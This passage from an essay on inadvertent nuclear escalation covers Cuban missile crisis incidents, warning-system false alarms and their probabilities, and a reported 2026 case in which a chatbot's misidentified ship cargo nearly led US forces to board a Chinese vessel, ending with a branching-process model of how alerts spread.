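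The same day, a second U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace while returning from the North Pole, where it had been collecting air samples to look for traces of Soviet nuclear tests. According to Wright, the northern lights had kept the pilot from navigating by the stars. Soviet fighters took off to intercept the plane, and American fighters from Alaska went to protect it. The American fighters carried nuclear air-to-air missiles, and Wright says that DEFCON 3 let each pilot decide whether to fire them. The pilots stayed calm, and the U-2 got home.

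The U-2 flew over the Soviet Union that day without anyone in either capital having decided to send it there. The air force had scheduled the flight before the crisis and nobody had cancelled it, although another U-2 had strayed over Soviet territory for more than an hour on 30 August. Kennedy commented that "there is always some sonofabitch who doesn't get the word". Glaeser thinks this puts too much blame on individuals, since any large organisation has routines that are harmless in peacetime but provocative in a crisis. Khrushchev pointed out to Kennedy the next day that the Soviet Union could have taken the plane for the forerunner of a bomber attack. After the incident, McNamara stopped further air-sampling flights.

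### Submarine B-59

The US Navy was also hunting Soviet submarines near Cuba. On 23 October Kennedy telephoned the Pentagon to forbid using depth charges to force the submarines to the surface. After talking to McNamara, he allowed practice charges, which are loud but unlikely to do damage. The United States sent Moscow a description of the signals it would use, but Morgan finds no evidence that the description reached the submarine captains.

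American commanders did not know that each of the four Soviet submarines carried a nuclear torpedo. On 27 October their ships surrounded one of the submarines, B-59, which had been underwater for days and was out of contact with Moscow. Its batteries were nearly empty, the temperature inside had risen above 49°C, and men were fainting. Sailors on at least one destroyer had wrapped practice charges in cardboard so that they would sink further before exploding, and as a result they went off beside the submarines instead of far above. The Americans intended the charges as a signal, but B-59's crew could not tell whether a war had started.

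The best-known account of what followed dates from a 2002 conference in Havana. Lawrence Journal-World's *Papers* reported that only a third officer's intervention had stopped a nuclear attack, and quoted Thomas Blanton, director of the National Security Archive, as saying that "a guy named Arkhipov saved the world". In Wright's retelling, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, decided to fire and a second officer agreed, but Vasili Arkhipov, the submarine brigade's chief of staff, happened to be aboard B-59 and overruled them.

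*The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots* (Mozgovoi, 2002) includes an account by Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on board. Orlov said that while the submarine was under water, Savitsky shouted that they would sink the Americans and die doing it. According to Orlov, Savitsky then calmed down, consulted Arkhipov and the deputy political officer, and decided to surface.

Morgan places the dangerous moment later, after B-59 had surfaced, and thinks the submarine was further from firing than earlier writers believed. An American plane fired warning shots on either side of the bow, and searchlights blinded the men in the conning tower. Savitsky thought an attack had begun, ordered his officers below and shouted that he was going down to launch the torpedo. An officer carrying signalling equipment briefly blocked the ladder, which gave Arkhipov time to persuade Savitsky that the Americans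 were signalling aggressively but not attacking.

Arkhipov also described the scene on the surface in a 1997 speech, *Vice-Admiral Vasili Arkhipov Presentation at the Conference on the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Arkhipov, 1997). In extracts published by the National Security Archive, he recalled planes passing 20 to 30 metres overhead and more than 300 shells from automatic cannon. He began the speech by attacking a newspaper article that he thought had been written to denigrate the submariners, so he had a reason to emphasise how severely the Americans had provoked them. The National Security Archive (2022) says only that his speech "implicitly confirms" the reports of a near-launch. The accounts agree that Savitsky did not fire and that Arkhipov helped to restrain him, but they differ on when this happened and how far the preparations went.

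It is also unclear whether Savitsky was allowed to fire. Wright says the captains had authority to use the torpedoes. Conference materials reproduced in Daily Kos' *National Security Archive* (2003) give a narrower rule, that they could use them only if depth charges or gunfire made a hole in the hull. Glaeser says the charges damaged B-59, but none of these accounts mentions a hole, so a launch would have been unauthorised under the narrower rule. Either way, Savitsky may have been physically able to launch, since his crew already had custody of the weapon.

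These differences matter for judging trigger rules. If Wright's account is correct, a rule requiring two officers had already failed, and the launch stopped only because a third man was on board by chance. If the crew's accounts are correct, there may have been no vote. Instead, one officer talked another out of a launch he had threatened in a rage, which no rule can guarantee.

### Nuclear weapons on the island

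By Morgan's count, the Soviet Union sent 164 nuclear warheads to Cuba. Sixty were for missiles that could reach the United States, although 24 of these missiles never arrived. The other 104 were tactical warheads for use in and around Cuba, mostly on cruise missiles that could hit an invasion fleet or the American base at Guantánamo Bay. American leaders did not learn about the tactical warheads until 1992. On 26 October 1962, the head of the CIA had shown Kennedy a photograph of a short-range launcher that could fire nuclear rockets, but nobody followed this up.

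According to Morgan, Pliyev initially had authority to use tactical nuclear weapons against a landing, but Moscow retained that authority when Khrushchev sent more of them in response to Kennedy's warning in September. Nikolai Beloborodov, the officer in charge of the warheads, later wrote that he moved some closer to remote units to save time "once we received the special orders", which suggests that he expected an order from above before anyone used them. The evidence best fits local permission early on and central control during the crisis itself, but it does not rule out that some officers still believed the earlier permission was in force.

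The technical barriers to a launch were weak. The cruise missile warheads had no security devices, and Morgan says that a lieutenant and a couple of technicians could have launched a missile. Near Guantánamo, crews were waiting for orders with three cruise missiles whose warheads were about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Storing warheads away from missiles was one of the main Soviet safeguards, and Beloborodov weakened it by moving warheads forward.

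Morgan treats the shooting down of Anderson's plane as a test of what local officers would have done in an invasion, since they had expected an attack and so broke an order from Moscow. The comparison is limited because firing at a spy plane is a much smaller step than using a nuclear weapon, which no officer on either side did in 1962. But in an invasion, with their units under bombardment, many officers would have faced far more pressure than Grechko did. Beloborodov wrote that the Soviet forces were outnumbered ten to one and could have repelled a massive assault only with tactical nuclear weapons.

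American planners misjudged this danger. In a memo of 2 November, Taylor told Kennedy that the invasion plan was feasible as long as nobody used battlefield nuclear weapons. If the Cubans were "foolhardy" enough to do so, American forces would respond at once with "overwhelming nuclear force" against military targets. Taylor was thinking of a Cuban decision, but the weapons belonged to Soviet units, and he did not know how many there were. The tactical warheads were meant to defeat an invasion, but they did nothing to deter one because Khrushchev had kept them secret.

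### Political, strategic and tactical levels

In *Use of Naval Force in Crises*, a dissertation based largely on American naval operations, Bouchard (1988) gives a general account of how this kind of separation arises. In his model of *stratified interaction*, the two sides in a crisis deal with each other on three levels. Political leaders bargain, large commands raise and lower their readiness, and ships, aircraft and units at the scene manoeuvre around one another. Interaction becomes stratified when leaders have delegated control, the forces at the scene are tightly coupled, and the crisis is acute. Each level can then develop its own sequence of moves and responses.

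Stratification is not dangerous in itself. Leaders cannot steer every ship, and they use standing instructions, such as rules of engagement, to keep local decisions in line with their aims. The danger comes when the levels *decouple*, meaning that what happens at the scene no longer fits the leaders' strategy. Bouchard lists seven possible causes:

- poor communications or information
- impaired decision-making by leaders
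- events at the scene that move too fast
- ambiguous orders
- orders that do not suit the tactical situation
- unsuitable standing instructions
- deliberate disobedience

To establish that decoupling occurred, a historian needs to find at least one of these causes and show that local officers decided differently than their leaders would have.

The second requirement keeps us from calling every local decision a loss of control in hindsight. The shooting down of Anderson's plane meets it, because the deputies could not reach Pliyev and Khrushchev had forbidden the shot. The flight that strayed from the Arctic probably meets it too, since Kennedy would hardly have wanted it that day. The move to DEFCON 2 may not, because the Joint Chiefs ordered it and their civilian superiors apparently knew, but Power's open broadcast might.

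Bouchard also argues that the fear of acting second can differ between levels of command. Leaders may feel that it is safe to wait while a captain with a hostile ship close by believes that the first shot will decide the fight. The standoff around B-59 fits this description. Khrushchev was working towards a settlement while Savitsky, with American aircraft passing low overhead, thought he was about to be attacked. Schelling's problem of reciprocal fear can therefore arise between two vessels even when it barely affects their governments.

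Escalation can also stay at one level. Bouchard distinguishes six patterns, ranging from unified interaction, through brief decoupling and decoupling that ends when the forces disengage, to inadvertent escalation at the tactical or strategic level. A clash at sea need not become a war if someone higher up chooses not to retaliate, as Kennedy did after the U-2 was shot down.

His four main cases are the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1958, the Cuban missile crisis, and the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973. In each, American naval forces operated close to forces that could attack them, and fighting between the United States and the other side was possible, but it never escalated to war between them. In 1958, for example, China shelled Quemoy, an island held by the rival Nationalist government on Taiwan, and the US Navy escorted Nationalist supply convoys there and patrolled the strait. The crisis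 faded in October, after China announced that it would not fire on even-numbered days. President Eisenhower's restraint also helped. Burr and Kimball note that he told his commanders they could use only conventional weapons at first if fighting broke out.

None of the four crises led to war, which is encouraging but a weak basis for estimating risk. Because none escalated, Bouchard could not observe escalation directly, so he looked for conditions that may have prevented it. Without cases that ended in war, it is hard to know which conditions made the difference. He also examined four attacks on American ships outside such crises, beginning with the Tonkin Gulf incident of 1964. Congress responded by authorising the use of force in Vietnam, so a small, confused clash can have large consequences when leaders are ready to act on it.

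Bouchard also wrote in 1988, before the most alarming evidence about Cuba came out. B-59's near-launch became known only in the 1990s, and the tactical warheads in 1992. Without that evidence, the navy's pursuit of Soviet submarines could reasonably have looked like a series of tense encounters between conventional forces. The later evidence doesn't change how the crisis ended, but it shows that the local incidents were much closer to disaster than they had seemed.

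### Luck and restraint

Blanton (2022), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60*, writes that a cascade of human errors on 27 October nearly started a world war. Morgan likewise calls the crisis a near miss and credits its outcome partly to good luck. Burr and Kimball put more weight on the leaders' motives. Neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev wanted war, and both settled partly because they feared that events would get out of control.

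There is good evidence that leaders on both sides showed restraint. Khrushchev turned back ships carrying military equipment, and Kennedy ordered the navy to give suspect ships a chance to turn around. Kennedy also instructed his commanders not to release the warheads of the Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy, even if the missiles came under attack. McNamara required officers to call Washington before boarding a Soviet ship, although the head of the navy angrily told him that blockades were the navy's business. On 27 October, McNamara told the navy to stay away from an approaching Soviet freighter.

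But these orders could only restrain people who received them and whose actions the leaders had thought to control. The Arctic flight went ahead despite Kennedy's caution, and Khrushchev could not speak to Savitsky while B-59 was submerged. In those cases the outcome depended on local restraint, and partly on who happened to be there. The pilots over Alaska stayed calm, and Arkhipov was in the conning tower. An outcome can therefore be due to both luck and restraint, since it can be a matter of luck whether the person with the weapon shows restraint.

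Two other episodes support this, though one may never have happened. On 28 October radar operators in New Jersey reported a missile flying from Cuba towards Florida. A test tape had simulated a launch just as a satellite appeared where the missile would have been. Wright says the office that normally warned the operators about satellites was busy with the crisis, and the radars meant to check the reading were not working. The alarm ended when no explosion followed. Wright also describes a mistaken order to launch 32 nuclear cruise missiles from the Japanese island of Okinawa, which Captain William Bassett refused to carry out without confirmation. Glaeser notes that no documents have been found to support the oral accounts of that order, so it is weak evidence.

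Survival alone is weak evidence of how large the danger was. Suppose, using invented numbers, that five independent incidents each had a 5 per cent chance of leading to the use of a nuclear weapon. The chance of getting through all five would be about 77 per cent. If the chance each time were 20 per cent, it would still be about 33 per cent, so a peaceful outcome would not be very surprising even if the risks were large. The incidents in 1962 were not really independent, because each one could frighten the leaders into being more careful, or wear them down and make the next mistake more likely.

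The first effect seems to have been stronger in Moscow. Morgan argues that the unauthorised shootdown, together with an alarming message from Castro, made Khrushchev more determined to settle. Castro had dictated a letter saying that the Soviet Union should launch a full nuclear strike if the Americans invaded. The timing suggests that the letter mattered less than Khrushchev later implied. A telegram announcing it reached Moscow on the afternoon of 27 October, but the full text arrived at 1 p.m. on 28 October, after the Soviet leadership had met that morning to accept Kennedy's terms. Still, the shootdown, which neither leader had ordered, seems to have helped end the crisis because fear made Khrushchev more willing to yield, as it does to players in the game of chicken.

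It is uncertain how long this restraint would have lasted. Kennedy had told the military to be ready to attack on 29 or 30 October. Glaeser thinks he would more likely than not have ordered an invasion if Khrushchev had refused to back down, partly because of pressure at home. During the crisis Kennedy agreed with his brother Robert that Congress would have impeached him if he had done nothing. But Kennedy also gave up the Jupiter missiles, which was more than most of his advisers wanted to concede, and this suggests he might have looked for another way out.

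Fear of losing control can restrain leaders only if they know about the dangers. When Kennedy weighed an invasion on 27 October, he knew about the two U-2s but not about the torpedo on B-59 or the nuclear cruise missiles near Guantánamo.

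## How often warning systems raise false alarms, and what has stopped them

The false report of a missile from Cuba in October 1962 ended when no explosion followed. Engineers have since built systems that report an attack long before anything lands, so that a government can get its bombers off the ground or fire its missiles before it loses them. This also means that a government could retaliate before it learns that a warning was false.

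### From the sensor to the president

In *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, Marsh (1985) traced an American warning through each step of the system then in use. An infrared satellite detected the hot exhaust of a rising missile within about two minutes. Ground computers estimated where the missile was launched from and where it was heading, then sent the result to the command posts. The most important was NORAD, a joint American and Canadian command under a mountain in Colorado.

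Warning satellites detect the heat of a missile's exhaust, and a few minutes later radar may detect the missile itself. Because the two sense different things, a natural event that misleads one is unlikely to mislead the other. In 1960, for example, a radar in Greenland gave a false warning after picking up echoes from the moon, according to the National Security Archive. An infrared satellite would have detected no exhaust.

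Staff assessed a warning in up to three conferences. A duty officer at any of four command posts could call a *missile display conference*, in which the posts compared what they saw and NORAD called the sensor sites to ask whether their screens agreed. If the screens agreed, the head of NORAD called a *threat assessment conference*. This brought in senior officers, including the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who could order precautions such as preparing bombers for take-off. The president joined only at a *missile attack conference*, which nobody had ever called when Marsh wrote. There, the head of NORAD would say how confident he was in the warning.

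The table gives Marsh's estimates of the minutes left before impact at each step.

| Step | Missile from a Soviet silo | Missile from a submarine off the coast |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | 30 | 12 |
| A satellite detects the missile | 28 | 10 |
| Computers report a threat, and a display conference can begin | 27.5 | 9.5 |
| A radar confirms the threat | 20.5 to 24.5 | 2.5 to 6.5 |
| NORAD gives the president its assessment | 20 to 24 | 2 to 6 |
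| Last moment to order a launch | 3 to 6 | 3 to 6 |

The last row allows for the time that crews need to decode an order, check it and launch. Marsh estimated three minutes if everything went smoothly, but thought six minutes was more realistic because of shock and disbelief. A president would therefore have 14 to 21 minutes to decide how to respond to a missile launched from a silo. For a missile launched from a submarine, the president would have three minutes at best, and the last chance to respond could pass before a radar had confirmed anything.

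### One sensor, two sensors or an explosion

A government that intends to launch on warning has to choose how much evidence to demand. Under a one-sensor rule, a satellite report is enough once the sensor site confirms it. Under a two-sensor rule, which Marsh describes as American policy, a second kind of sensor must also show the missile. (Marsh calls only the first of these launch on warning and the second *launch under attack*, but in both cases the missiles leave before anything has landed.)

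Marsh estimated how often the one-sensor and two-sensor rules might fail. Between 1978 and 1980 NORAD held six threat assessment conferences, all caused by false alarms, and Marsh took this as a rate of about one a year. Under the one-sensor rule, a president might face a false warning of attack every year. Under the two-sensor rule, two false alarms would have to overlap for at least the three minutes that a launch takes, so with a flight time of 30 minutes they would have to begin within 27 minutes of each other. If alarms are independent and come about once a year, the chance that a second follows so soon after a first is 27 divided by the number of minutes in a year, or about 0.005 per cent. Such an overlap would take more than 19,000 years to occur, on average.

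The first figure is probably too pessimistic, because in all six cases the sensor sites saw no launch on their own screens, so none of these alarms would have met even the one-sensor rule as Marsh defines it. The second is probably too optimistic, because Marsh's calculation leaves out common-cause errors. The faults in these cases arose somewhere between the sensors and the command posts, and a fault in a computer that handles both kinds of data could produce a false satellite report and a matching radar track at the same moment. Asking the sites directly stopped these false alarms.

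The two-sensor rule may also weaken in a crisis. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, quote Bruce Blair's account that NORAD in effect gave satellites, radars and strategic intelligence equal weight, and that any two were enough for a high-confidence warning. If intelligence already pointed to war, a single sensor could therefore have been enough. Even the unexplained loss of a sensor might have counted as a sign of attack, since saboteurs could have caused it.

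The Soviet Union preferred to wait for nuclear explosions before ordering a launch. Until then it would at most have sent the preliminary command, which made a launch possible without ordering one. Podvig explains that in the 1970s American missiles were not accurate enough to disarm the country, so it was able to wait. It also had no radars far enough forward to give its leaders much time. In the early 1980s it began strengthening its forces so that it could retaliate during an attack, but still only after the first explosions. An explosion is much harder to mistake than a dot on a screen, but a country that waits for one has to absorb the first blows and rely on enough of its missiles surviving them.

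### Turning alarm rates into probabilities

A false alarm that is unlikely on any given day can become quite likely over a long crisis. Suppose that alarms arrive independently, at an average rate of x a year. The chance of at least one in a period of T years is

P = 1 − e^(−xT)

where e is about 2.718. Statisticians call this a Poisson process. If operators resolve 99 alarms in every 100, the rate of unresolved alarms is a hundredth of x. If several countries run warning systems, their rates add.

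In 1981 NORAD held 186 display conferences to evaluate possible threats. If 1 per cent of these had stayed unresolved until the decision time ran out, there would have been 1.86 dangerous alarms that year. At that rate, the chance of at least one during a 30-day crisis would be 14 per cent for one country, 26 per cent for two and 46 per cent for four, even if every country's system were equally reliable. The estimate also depends on the year used. NORAD's count rose from 43 in 1977 to 255 in 1983, with an average of about 143. For two countries, these lowest and highest counts give chances of 7 and 34 per cent.

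The 1 per cent is an assumption, but Barrett and colleagues offer a way to estimate such a figure. In their model, the time needed to resolve an alarm follows an exponential distribution with an average of about 3.5 minutes, so the share still unresolved after w minutes is e^(−w/3.5). After 16 minutes, 1 per cent are unresolved. An American president who has to respond to submarine missiles on the evidence of one sensor has about three and a quarter minutes, a mid-range value in the model, and 40 per cent of alarms are still unresolved by then. An alarm indicating a launch from a nearby submarine is therefore far more dangerous than one indicating a launch from a distant silo, even if operators investigate both equally fast.

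### Two estimates of the danger

*Accidental Nuclear War* (Wallace, Crissey and Sennott, 1986) concluded that a lengthy crisis would have about a 50 per cent chance of producing a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack. The estimate assumes that the superpowers would launch on warning during the crisis. Wallace and colleagues thought both expected to be forced to do so, because short missile flight times would leave them almost no time to decide. The figure is the chance of a severe false alarm, and a leader who received one might still refuse to launch.

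The false alarm rate depends heavily on which events are counted. Marsh criticised an earlier model by Sennott and Crissey for counting every display conference about a possible threat as a false alarm, and for assuming that retaliation would follow automatically if an alarm stayed unresolved for too long. According to Marsh, NORAD held more conferences each year because its sensors were more sensitive, the Soviet Union was testing more missiles and the Joint Chiefs had revised the rules for calling a conference.

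Marsh is right that a busier system is not necessarily more dangerous. However, NORAD resolved these alarms in peacetime, when its staff could take a few extra minutes and had little reason to expect an attack. Its success is only weak evidence of how it would have done in a crisis.

Barrett and colleagues estimated the yearly chance that the United States or Russia would launch missiles because of a false alarm. In their model, a false alarm has to occur and reach the country's leader, who then has to decide to launch in response. They ran the model 10,000 times, drawing a value for each uncertain quantity from a set range. The mean result was 2 per cent a year and the median 0.9 per cent, with 90 per cent of the results between 0.02 and 7 per cent. If leaders believe warnings only during a crisis, the mean falls to 1 per cent and the median to 0.3 per cent.

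These results vary so widely partly because there is almost no evidence about what a leader would do. For a crisis, the model treats every probability of launching, from zero to one, as equally likely. For calm periods, it adds a single case, a Norwegian research rocket in 1995. Barrett and colleagues believe that Russia's president considered a launch then and decided against it. Including this case lowers the average probability of a launch from a half to a third.

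Podvig doubts that the 1995 alarm reached the president in this way. If he is right, the model has no example of restraint left, and its estimate of the risk rises. But learning that a famous scare was minor should make people less worried, so this part of the result reflects the modellers' starting assumption much more than actual events.

The estimate also depends on decision time. If both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, and each believed the other was doing so, the median would fall from 0.9 to 0.3 per cent. The estimate depends on the assumed frequency of crises too. Barrett and colleagues treat one crisis in 50 years as most likely, which amounts to counting only the Cuban missile crisis.

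The 1986 and 2013 estimates both rely on NORAD's records for 1977 to 1983. Barrett and colleagues say that NORAD has not released such figures since the mid-1980s, so outsiders can't easily tell whether the rate has changed. They also assume that the Soviet and Russian systems worked much like the American one, although the Soviet practice of waiting for explosions was very different.

As with the Cuban missile crisis, the fact that no nuclear war followed does little to narrow the range of risk estimates. Barrett and colleagues calculate that 37 years without an inadvertent nuclear war give reason to reject estimates above about 8 per cent a year. But if the true risk were 2 per cent a year, the chance of getting through those 37 years without one would still be nearly a half.

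### A training tape and a faulty chip

On 9 November 1979 NORAD's computers reported a large Soviet attack. *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe* (Kimball, 2019) describes how American bomber and missile forces went on full alert and an airborne command post known as the "doomsday plane" took off. A technician had caused the false alarm by mistakenly putting a training tape that simulated such an attack into a NORAD computer, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*.

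Staff were unlikely to spot the mistake on their screens, because the tape was designed to look like a real attack. But the tape did not affect the satellites and radars. When NORAD checked with the sensor sites, they had no sign of a launch.

In June 1980 a bad computer chip caused false alarms, according to an official briefing published by the National Security Archive. Displays suddenly showed large numbers of missiles, such as 200 or 2,000, and different command posts saw different numbers at different times. A real attack should have looked much the same to all of them, so the disagreement suggested an error. In one case the Pentagon's command centre opened a display conference and closed it about two minutes later. The Joint Chiefs afterwards redefined the conferences, and Strategic Air Command was to wait for NORAD's confidence rating before raising its readiness.

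The number of these alarms is uncertain. Phillips's *How Likely Is 'Accidental' Nuclear War?* counts five false alerts in two years, whereas the NORAD figures Marsh reproduces show four threat assessment conferences for 1979 and 1980 combined. After the 1979 alarm, Marshall Shulman, a State Department adviser, said such alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that the complacency about them disturbed him.

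The first responses to these alarms were reversible, because bombers, unlike missiles, could wait at holding positions for a further order or return to base. It is therefore reasonable to move bombers on weaker evidence than a missile launch would require, although an opponent who sees the bombers take off may go on alert too.

### The Soviet alarm of 1983 and the Russian alarm of 1995

On the night of 26 September 1983 a Soviet computer signalled that a satellite had detected a missile launch in the United States, and a few minutes later it signalled several more. The crew at the satellite command centre found nothing wrong with the equipment, but the picture from the satellite did not show the launches, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge, reported that the alarm was false.

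According to Podvig, Petrov thought that an attack without warning was unlikely and that a real one would involve more than a few missiles. He also knew that false alarms happened and that the system was new. It had formally entered service only nine months earlier.

The Soviet satellites watched the edge of the Earth, where a rising missile would stand out against black space. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* explains that this made them less likely than American satellites to mistake light from clouds or snow for a missile. But a military commission reportedly found that the software had still misread a signal in difficult lighting.

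Podvig thinks popular accounts exaggerate the danger when they say, as they often do, that Petrov prevented a nuclear war. The alarm seems to have gone automatically to the General Staff, so other officers could also have dismissed it. Alarms reached the General Staff fairly regularly, and there is no evidence that anyone there prepared to act on this one. If they had, they would at most have sent the preliminary command and waited for explosions.

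A Norwegian rocket took off on 25 January 1995 to study the upper atmosphere. A Russian radar on the Kola peninsula detected it climbing towards the North Pole. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice probably never reached the radar's operators. The rocket was also much larger than any Norway had launched from the same site before.

The next day President Boris Yeltsin said he had spoken to the military leadership during the incident through his "nuclear suitcase", the terminal that links Russia's leaders to their command system. Podvig finds that no knowledgeable source without a stake in the story has confirmed this. Some evidence suggests that officials only showed Yeltsin how the terminal worked the day after the launch. Even if the call took place, there is no account of anyone sending the preliminary command.

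Podvig also describes two Soviet alarms that resembled the American one of November 1979. In January 1978 the commander of a radar site in the Far East ran the site's combat computer in training mode to impress a visiting party official, without telling his superiors. The computer reported an attack from China, and the alarm reached every higher command centre, including that of the General Staff. The early-warning army's command centre called it off about seven minutes before the missiles would have landed. In March 1979 operators processed the path of an American missile, which they used for calibration, as if it were real. Neither alarm led to launch preparations.

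These cases support Podvig's view that Soviet procedures could handle a false alarm. He has less evidence of what senior officers were thinking in 1983. The Soviet record is thin, so the lack of evidence that anyone considered acting proves little. The military also took the 1983 alarm seriously enough to set up a high-level commission, which reported to the defence minister.

### How much disbelief is safe

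In the mid-1970s a malfunction sent an automatic order to about thirty Soviet missile command centres to put their forces on combat alert. Podvig reports that only one, a division headquarters, obeyed. The others recognised the order as a mistake and did not follow the standard procedure. The order was only to get ready, so no missiles would have been launched even if every centre had obeyed.

Most of these officers showed good judgement, but the case illustrates the unilateralist's curse. If each of thirty centres independently has a one-in-thirty chance of obeying a mistaken order, the chance that at least one obeys is 64 per cent. Relying on officers to disbelieve mistaken orders also raises the always/never dilemma, because they might ignore a real order too.

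Podvig thinks the poor reputation of Soviet warning equipment made the country safer, because operators tended to assume that an odd signal was a malfunction. They also expected nuclear war to begin only after a long crisis or a conventional war, which gave them a reason to dismiss an alarm in quiet times.

The reason to assume that an alarm is false can disappear in a crisis. Suppose, with invented numbers, that serious false alarms occur once a year and that a real surprise attack in peacetime would occur once in a thousand years. A peacetime alarm is then a thousand times more likely to be false than real, and Petrov's doubts are well founded. Now suppose that a crisis lasts 30 days and has a 10 per cent chance of ending in an attack. The chance of a false alarm during those 30 days is about 8 per cent, so an alarm is slightly more likely to be real than false. An operator who reasons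 as Petrov did would now conclude that the alarm is probably real, even though the equipment is as reliable as before.

### A chatbot and a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, a chatbot's error brought American forces close to boarding a Chinese ship in the Middle East. An intelligence report had falsely claimed that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported the case for CNN in September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

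Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* retells CNN's account of the incident. An analyst at Special Operations Command gave a chatbot information about the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, the kind of document officers usually trust, and circulated it.

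Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were already in the air when officials examined the report more closely. They found that the analyst had relied on AI and that the chatbot had got the cargo wrong. One of CNN's sources said the report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war".

This late second look stopped the operation, and what prompted it is not public. TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* notes that nobody has said which checks the report went through before it reached the boarding force. According to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, officials familiar with the government's AI systems said there was no single standard for checking what those systems produce. NORAD's staff in 1980 knew they had to ask the sensor sites. The equivalent here would have been to compare the report with the original intelligence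 before any aircraft took off, which apparently nobody did.

The report's standard layout probably made the error harder to notice, because it didn't show how the analyst reached the conclusion. One chatbot had combined the public and secret sources, so a single misreading could have affected everything in the report. Readers may also have thought that these sources independently supported the same finding.

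The story rests on anonymous sources, and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial product. The claim that the case "almost started a war" is one person's judgement. Boarding a ship is a much smaller step than launching a missile, and Washington and Beijing would have had time to talk afterwards. But people could have died in the boarding, and China would have had good reason to see it as a deliberate American decision.

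Similar errors seem likely. One of CNN's sources said that this was not an isolated case in the intelligence community, according to *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune*, from the Romanian outlet Știrile ProTV. TechRadar reports that more than 1.3 million people had used the Pentagon's AI platform, GenAI.mil, within five months and entered tens of millions of prompts. If one prompt in ten million led to a false report as serious as this one, thirty million prompts would produce three such reports on average, and the chance of at least one would be 95 per cent under a Poisson distribution.

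### Whether AI belongs in early warning

The best argument for using AI in early warning is that it could save time. Marsh found that the time spent processing sensor data was critical, because each minute saved gave decision-makers another minute. AI might also help operators find the cause of an alarm sooner. If it halved the average time needed to resolve an alarm in Barrett and colleagues' model, the share still unresolved after three and a quarter minutes would fall from 40 to 16 per cent, and the share unresolved after 16 minutes would fall from 1 to 0.01 per cent.

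Știrile ProTV reports that military officials also say the United States must not fall behind in adopting AI, because in a war with China or another rival the enemy might always be a step ahead.

But a government may use the time it saves to act sooner instead of thinking longer. Some experienced intelligence officials told CNN that AI had put pressure on analysts to produce and share reports faster, which led to mistakes. One source said that "AI allows you to get to a bad idea faster". Some warning systems already give up accuracy for speed. Nautilus Institute's *USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 Missile EW and NC3* (2026) describes an American doctrine for regional warnings that accepts some false warnings to alert people earlier.

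Developers would also have very little data for training and testing an AI system. Nobody has ever recorded a large nuclear missile attack, so they would have to rely on missile tests, past false alarms and simulations. The system might handle familiar problems such as strange lighting very well and still fail when something new went wrong. If the same model interpreted both satellite and radar data, one flaw could affect both, and the two-sensor rule would lose much of its value.

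A more accurate system could also weaken the skepticism that protected people in the past. Several of CNN's sources said young analysts in particular were used to AI tools and more likely to trust them without enough questioning. If AI prevented nine out of ten false alarms, but officers became ten times as likely to believe the rest, they would believe as many false alarms as before.

AI is easiest to justify as a tool for finding innocent explanations of an alarm. A wrong explanation might delay the response to a real attack, but that is a smaller risk for a country whose forces can survive the first explosions. Counting an AI system's conclusion as a second source is hardest to justify, since the system may only be repeating an error in its input data.

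## How one side's precautions become the other side's alarm

Staff found within minutes that the American alarms of 1979 and 1980 were false, but by then command planes had taken off and crews were preparing bombers. A Soviet officer who saw this would have had to judge whether it was a precaution or the start of an attack. The levee boards face the same difficulty. If East misreads its gauge and sends a firing crew to the bank, North sees the lamps and sends a crew of its own. East then has what looks like a second reason to think something is wrong.

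In a list of Cold War mishaps, the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, a disarmament group, describes how such precautions could lead to war. One side raises its readiness while it checks a false alarm. The other side detects the change and raises its own readiness. This seems to confirm the alarm, but it isn't evidence for it, because the first side's precautions caused the response.

The political scientist Bracken, in *Instabilities in the Control of Nuclear Forces*, traces the danger to tight coupling. A conventional army could sacrifice part of its force to save the rest. A nuclear force has less room to do this, because one enemy submarine might destroy many of its bombers or kill its leaders. It therefore reacts at once to small threats, with responses planned in advance. In 1980, a faulty 46-cent chip led crews to ready about a hundred B-52 bombers, and a command plane took off from Hawaii.

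Bracken thinks the American and Soviet forces had in some respects become a single system because each side monitored the other so closely with its sensors. Each could even monitor the other's warning network. In a crisis, NORAD might have taken the loss of a sensor as a sign of attack, so an equipment failure could have started the loop of precaution and alarm without anyone reporting a missile.

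Bracken thinks a single fault is very unlikely to start a war in peacetime, because staff have so many ways to check, and worries more about several odd events at once during a crisis. On the night of 5 November 1956, while Britain and France were attacking Egypt and Hungary was in revolt, the American headquarters in Europe received reports of unidentified jets over Turkey, a hundred Soviet fighters over Syria, a British bomber shot down there, and the Soviet fleet moving through the Dardanelles. The jets were actually swans, the fighters were a much smaller escort for Syria's president, the bomber had mechanical trouble, and the fleet was on a scheduled exercise. Each report made the others easier to believe. The Turkish air force had also gone on alert because of the swans, so the headquarters learned of a false alarm and a reaction to it in the same message.

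### A model of how alerts spread

A branching process, which mathematicians use to study how families and epidemics grow, can illustrate the loop. The numbers here are invented, since nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose each alert sets off m further alerts on average. The first alert leads to m others, those lead to m² more, and so on. As long as m is below 1, the expected total, counting the first alert, is

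1 + m + m² + m³ + … = 1/(1 − m)

This gives an expected total of two alerts when m is 0.5 and ten when m is 0.9. A little extra nervousness therefore adds many more alerts when people are already nervous. Raising m from 0.5 to 0.55 adds about a fifth of an alert, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 adds ten.

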